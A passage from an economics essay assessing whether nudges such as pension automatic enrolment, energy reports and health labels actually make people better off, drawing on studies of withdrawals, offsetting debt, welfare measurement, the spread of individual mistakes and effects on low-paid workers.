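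When the researchers looked only at the first year and made the optimistic assumptions of early research, the policies seemed to raise saving by an average of 2.6 per cent of pay. When they counted everything they could, the increase was 0.6 per cent. At the four companies that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the estimate fell from 2.0 per cent to 1.5 once they allowed for employees who were not automatically enrolled catching up later, and for employer contributions that people forfeit by leaving too soon. Accounting for withdrawals reduced it to 0.7 per cent, or 0.6 after adjusting for differences between the two groups.

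Withdrawals matter so much because American workers can take their savings in cash when they leave a job, and on average they took 42 per cent. If the balance was under $1,000, the employer could close the account and send a cheque without asking the worker. A default that takes 3 per cent of a $30,000 salary saves $900 in a year. If the worker then leaves and receives a cheque, she owes income tax on it, as she would have on ordinary pay, and usually a 10 per cent penalty, unless she puts the money into another retirement account within 60 days. If she pays the penalty, she loses $90 and gets part of her salary late, and apart from any interest, she gains nothing in return.

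The yearly increases in contributions also had less effect than expected. An influential study had found that about 85 per cent of employees accept them when they are the default, but in 21 plans that Choi and colleagues examined, 43 per cent accepted the first increase and 29 per cent accepted the third. Many who accepted would have raised their contributions at a similar pace anyway.

Nine companies are a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people who leave will behave the same way at their next employer, with the same kind of plan. Its inputs look typical, though. In a set of more than two million savers, 40 per cent of those leaving a job cashed out their whole account. Reuter (2024) reviewed the literature in *Plan Design and Participant Behavior in Defined Contribution Retirement Plans* and also found that the long-run effects on saving are smaller than the short-run ones.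 But an extra 0.6 per cent of pay is still about a fifth of what comparable employees were saving without automatic enrolment, or $240 a year on a salary of $40,000.

On these findings, automatic enrolment does less for retirement than its reputation suggests, but it also controls people's choices less than Hausman and Welch feared. At the companies that introduced it, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

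### Where the extra savings come from

Saving more in a pension may not make people richer if they save less elsewhere or borrow to replace the money. Britain staggered the dates from which employers had to enrol their staff in a pension, so researchers could compare workers enrolled earlier and later. NBER's *Workers Auto-enrolled in Pensions Save, but also Borrow, More* (2024) reports that the average enrolled worker saved an extra £32 to £38 and took on an extra £7 of unsecured debt each month, with the debt offsetting about a fifth of the saving. After four years, enrolled workers were also 1.9 percentage points more likely to have a mortgage.

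Workers who take on more debt aren't necessarily worse off. Only £13 to £15 of the monthly saving came from the worker's own pay, and the employer and the tax system added the rest. Someone who has just become richer may sensibly borrow a little, although some people may have borrowed because they kept spending as before. Enrolled workers became less likely to default on their debts, and their credit scores rose. VoxEU's *The effect of automatic enrolment on debt* describes a study of civilian US Army employees that found no rise in financial distress, or in debt other than car loans and first mortgages. The results for those two kinds of debt were less clear.

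Choukhmane and Palmer (2025), in *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare*, linked pension records to bank accounts, so they could also see people's spending. Britain raised the minimum pension contribution, employer and worker combined, from 2 to 5 per cent of salary in 2018 and to 8 per cent in 2019. For every £1 that the increases took from monthly take-home pay, people cut their spending by 34p. They covered the other 66p by drawing down their bank balances or borrowing on credit cards.

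This average combines two different responses. People with little money in the bank cut their spending most, especially on things like restaurants and leisure. People with plenty of savings moved some of them into the pension and spent about as much as before. If someone saves too little because of present bias, a policy can correct the mistake only by getting that person to spend less now. Moving money between accounts may get a worker some tax relief, but it doesn't correct any mistake. These results fit well with Rizzo and Whitman's warning that people respond to steering by changing something else.

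The jump in enrolment is real, but it measures only how many people belong to a plan. Showing that a default makes people better off also requires evidence of what membership did for people who would have joined two years later anyway, who withdrew the money when they left their job, or who already had equivalent savings elsewhere.

### What a nudge costs the people who receive it

Economists have two main ways to measure whether a nudge makes people better off. The simpler one is to find out how much recipients would pay to keep getting it, or to avoid it. Allcott and Kessler did this with home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'.

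Evaluations of these letters usually add up the value of the energy people save and subtract the cost of sending the letters. This leaves out what households lose, such as comfort. Suppose a family saves $10 by turning down the heating, but would have paid $6 to be warmer and $3 not to feel guilty about the comparison. The family gains $1, but the usual method counts $10. In Allcott and Kessler's field experiment, the letters did more good than harm overall, but the usual method overstated the gain because it ignored significant losses to recipients. Some households would have paid not to get the letters.

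Judged by their own standards, those households are worse off, and an easy way to unsubscribe would help them. It wouldn't settle whether an energy company should write to them, because the letters also cut emissions that harm other people. But a company that sends the letters for the sake of the climate should say so, and not claim that they benefit every customer.

Using willingness to pay to value a nudge respects people's own judgement of it, but a nudge is supposed to help when their judgement is poor. The amount a smoker would pay to avoid the pictures on cigarette packets doesn't show whether he finds them upsetting and useless or thinks they would make it harder to go on smoking.

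The other method is to estimate what people would choose if they were well informed and free of bias, and to measure how far the nudge moves them towards that choice. By this measure, a nudge can count as helping people who resent it. However, the method depends on knowing people's unbiased choices, which Sugden and others think may be unknowable. The main calculation in the 2026 comparison between nudges and taxes simply assumed that nudges reduce people's mistakes.

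Even a simple reminder can do harm that its designer doesn't see. Choi and colleagues cite Paolina Medina's finding that reminding people to pay their credit card bills led them to incur more bank overdraft fees. Presumably some of them paid the card bill with money they needed for something else. A researcher who counted only late card payments would have judged the reminder a success.

### Why an average effect can mislead

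A nudge that moves people in the right direction on average may not make them better off, because it may move the wrong people. Suppose that, by their own standards, Dana drinks two cans of sugary drink a day too many and Eli drinks the right amount. Suppose also that the harm to each is the square of their error, so doubling the error quadruples the harm. Drinking too little is also an error, because it means giving up a pleasure worth having.

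| Policy | Dana's error | Eli's error | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 2 | 0 | (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 |
| Nudge cuts each person's drinking by 1 | 1 | −1 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| Nudge cuts only Dana's drinking, by 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nudge cuts only Eli's drinking, by 2 | 2 | −2 | (4 + 4) / 2 = 4 |

All three nudges reduce average drinking by one can and bring the average error to zero, but one halves the harm, one removes it, and one doubles it. A trial that reported only averages would show no difference between them.

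Counted this way, the average harm always equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, which measures how spread out they are. Without a nudge, the average error and the variance are both 1, so the average harm is 1² + 1 = 2. The nudge that affects only Eli brings the average error to 0 but raises the variance to 4, so the average harm rises to 4.

Labels could easily work like the nudge in the last row, because a person who already watches their diet is more likely to read a health warning than a person who drinks too much and would rather not think about it. In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at how labels affect both the average mistake and the spread of mistakes. They ran experiments with fuel-economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks. The 2022 version of this work reported that both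 labels changed behaviour in the intended direction but may have made people worse off overall, because they increased the spread of mistakes.

That conclusion comes from a model and depends on estimates of each person's mistake. The general point doesn't depend on those estimates. It matters most where a government already has a well-designed tax, because if the tax has corrected the average error, a label can help only by reducing the spread of errors. The average effect is also irrelevant when sellers have a fixed amount to sell. If a label puts some buyers off, the price falls until other people buy what is left, so the label changes only who buys.

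The same arithmetic applies to pensions, where a default raises some people's saving and lowers others'. Suppose one worker would save nothing and another 6 per cent of pay, and a default leads both to save 3 per cent. Average saving doesn't change. If 6 per cent was right for both, the default changes their errors from 6 and 0 to 3 and 3. Average harm falls from 18 to 9, so the default did good that average saving doesn't show. But if the first worker was right to save nothing because she needed the money for rent, neither was making a mistake before and both are now. Average harm then rises from 0 to 9, though payroll records would be identical in the two cases.

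Choukhmane found that automatic enrolment makes people's savings considerably more equal. Whether that leaves them better off depends on why they accept the default. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, taking a different approach in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401k Plans*, similarly conclude that the best default depends on why people stick with it and on which of their choices one treats as a guide to their welfare. People may stick with a default because opting out is a nuisance, they procrastinate, they aren't paying attention, or the default influences their idea of a sensible rate.

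### Whether low-paid workers gain

Low-paid workers respond most to automatic enrolment, so a default, good or bad, affects them most. At the company that Madrian and Shea studied, participation in the lowest pay group was 13 per cent among earlier employees and 80 per cent among those enrolled automatically. Of the new employees earning less than $20,000 a year, 74 per cent kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, compared with 30 per cent of those earning $70,000 to $79,000.

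Some low-paid workers may have liked the default. But *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* suggests that defaults may influence them more strongly partly because they find it psychologically harder to make an active decision. In that study, a quarter of employees hadn't opted out of the 12 per cent rate after a year. In Choukhmane's model, the trouble of opting out is equivalent to losing $250. Even that modest sum would be more than a tenth of a month's pay for many workers.

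Oregon's state plan, OregonSaves, automatically enrols workers whose employers don't offer a pension. Their take-home pay averaged about $2,365 a month, and 38 per cent of them left their job each year. *Auto-Enrollment Retirement Plans for the People* reports that the average balance by April 2020 was $754. The most common reason for opting out was "I can't afford to save at this time", followed by having another retirement plan. These people used the opt-out as Sunstein and Thaler intended. We don't know how many of those who stayed in also couldn't afford to save but never got round to opting out.

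The strongest evidence that poorer workers benefit is that most of the new money in British pensions came from employers and the tax system, and that enrolled workers defaulted on their debts less often. In an earlier version of his paper, Choukhmane found that automatic enrolment has a negligible long-term effect on wealth except among the lowest earners. He concluded that it improves welfare if the policymaker is paternalistic or cares strongly about redistribution, which leaves other policymakers little reason to adopt it.

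The evidence against nudging people to save more is that those with little in the bank cut their spending most. That may be the help someone with present bias needs, but someone who is merely short of money has to go without now to be better off at 70. Choukhmane and Palmer tried to distinguish the two by looking for people who kept paying into a pension for years while carrying credit card debt. Their model could explain people doing this for six years only if they were present-biased, and it classified roughly half of the sample that way. If that is right, a policy that pushes everybody to save more corrects a mistake for only about half of them.

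### Stronger measures and the same question

The pension findings support Chater and Loewenstein's complaint that nudges do too little. In Choukhmane and Palmer's model, automatic enrolment alone barely changed people's lifetime welfare. Doubling employers' matching contributions helped only slightly more, because the subsidy went mostly to patient people who were already saving enough. The British reform, which combined automatic enrolment with higher minimum contributions, helped more. Its benefit was equivalent to raising everyone's spending in retirement by 0.5 per cent, or by 1.4 per cent for people with present bias.

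Sunstein could claim some credit for that result, because British workers can still opt out. But they can't choose a lower rate, and since 2019 those who leave have given up an employer contribution of at least 3 per cent of salary. The reform therefore combines a default with a large financial incentive. Opt-out rates didn't rise significantly as the minimum contribution increased, but this is weak evidence that workers approved, because leaving also became more expensive.

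Choi and colleagues suggest that the United States could raise saving by making it harder to withdraw money before retirement, or by making some saving compulsory, but they don't claim to have shown that this would make people better off. A worker who cashes out her pension when she leaves a job may be wasting it, or she may need it to pay the rent until she finds another. Locking the money away would help her in the first case and hurt her in the second. Conly's bans and mandates require the same facts about individuals that nudges do, and they are harder to escape when the planner gets those facts wrong.

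The evidence is weaker for Wright and Ginsburg's fear that people who don't make their own decisions lose the ability to do so. Choukhmane found that workers whose employer had automatically enrolled them in a pension plan were less likely to save at their next job if they had to sign up themselves. They may have lost the habit of deciding, or they may have felt less need to save because they already had a pension.

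The largest gain that Choukhmane and Palmer report, equivalent to 1.7 per cent more spending in retirement, came from raising the income that the government guarantees to retired people by £650 a year. A guaranteed income prevents people with present bias from using up their savings in the first few years after they stop work. But it also benefits people who plan well, because it insures them against living longer than their money lasts, so part of the case for it doesn't rely on anyone making a mistake.
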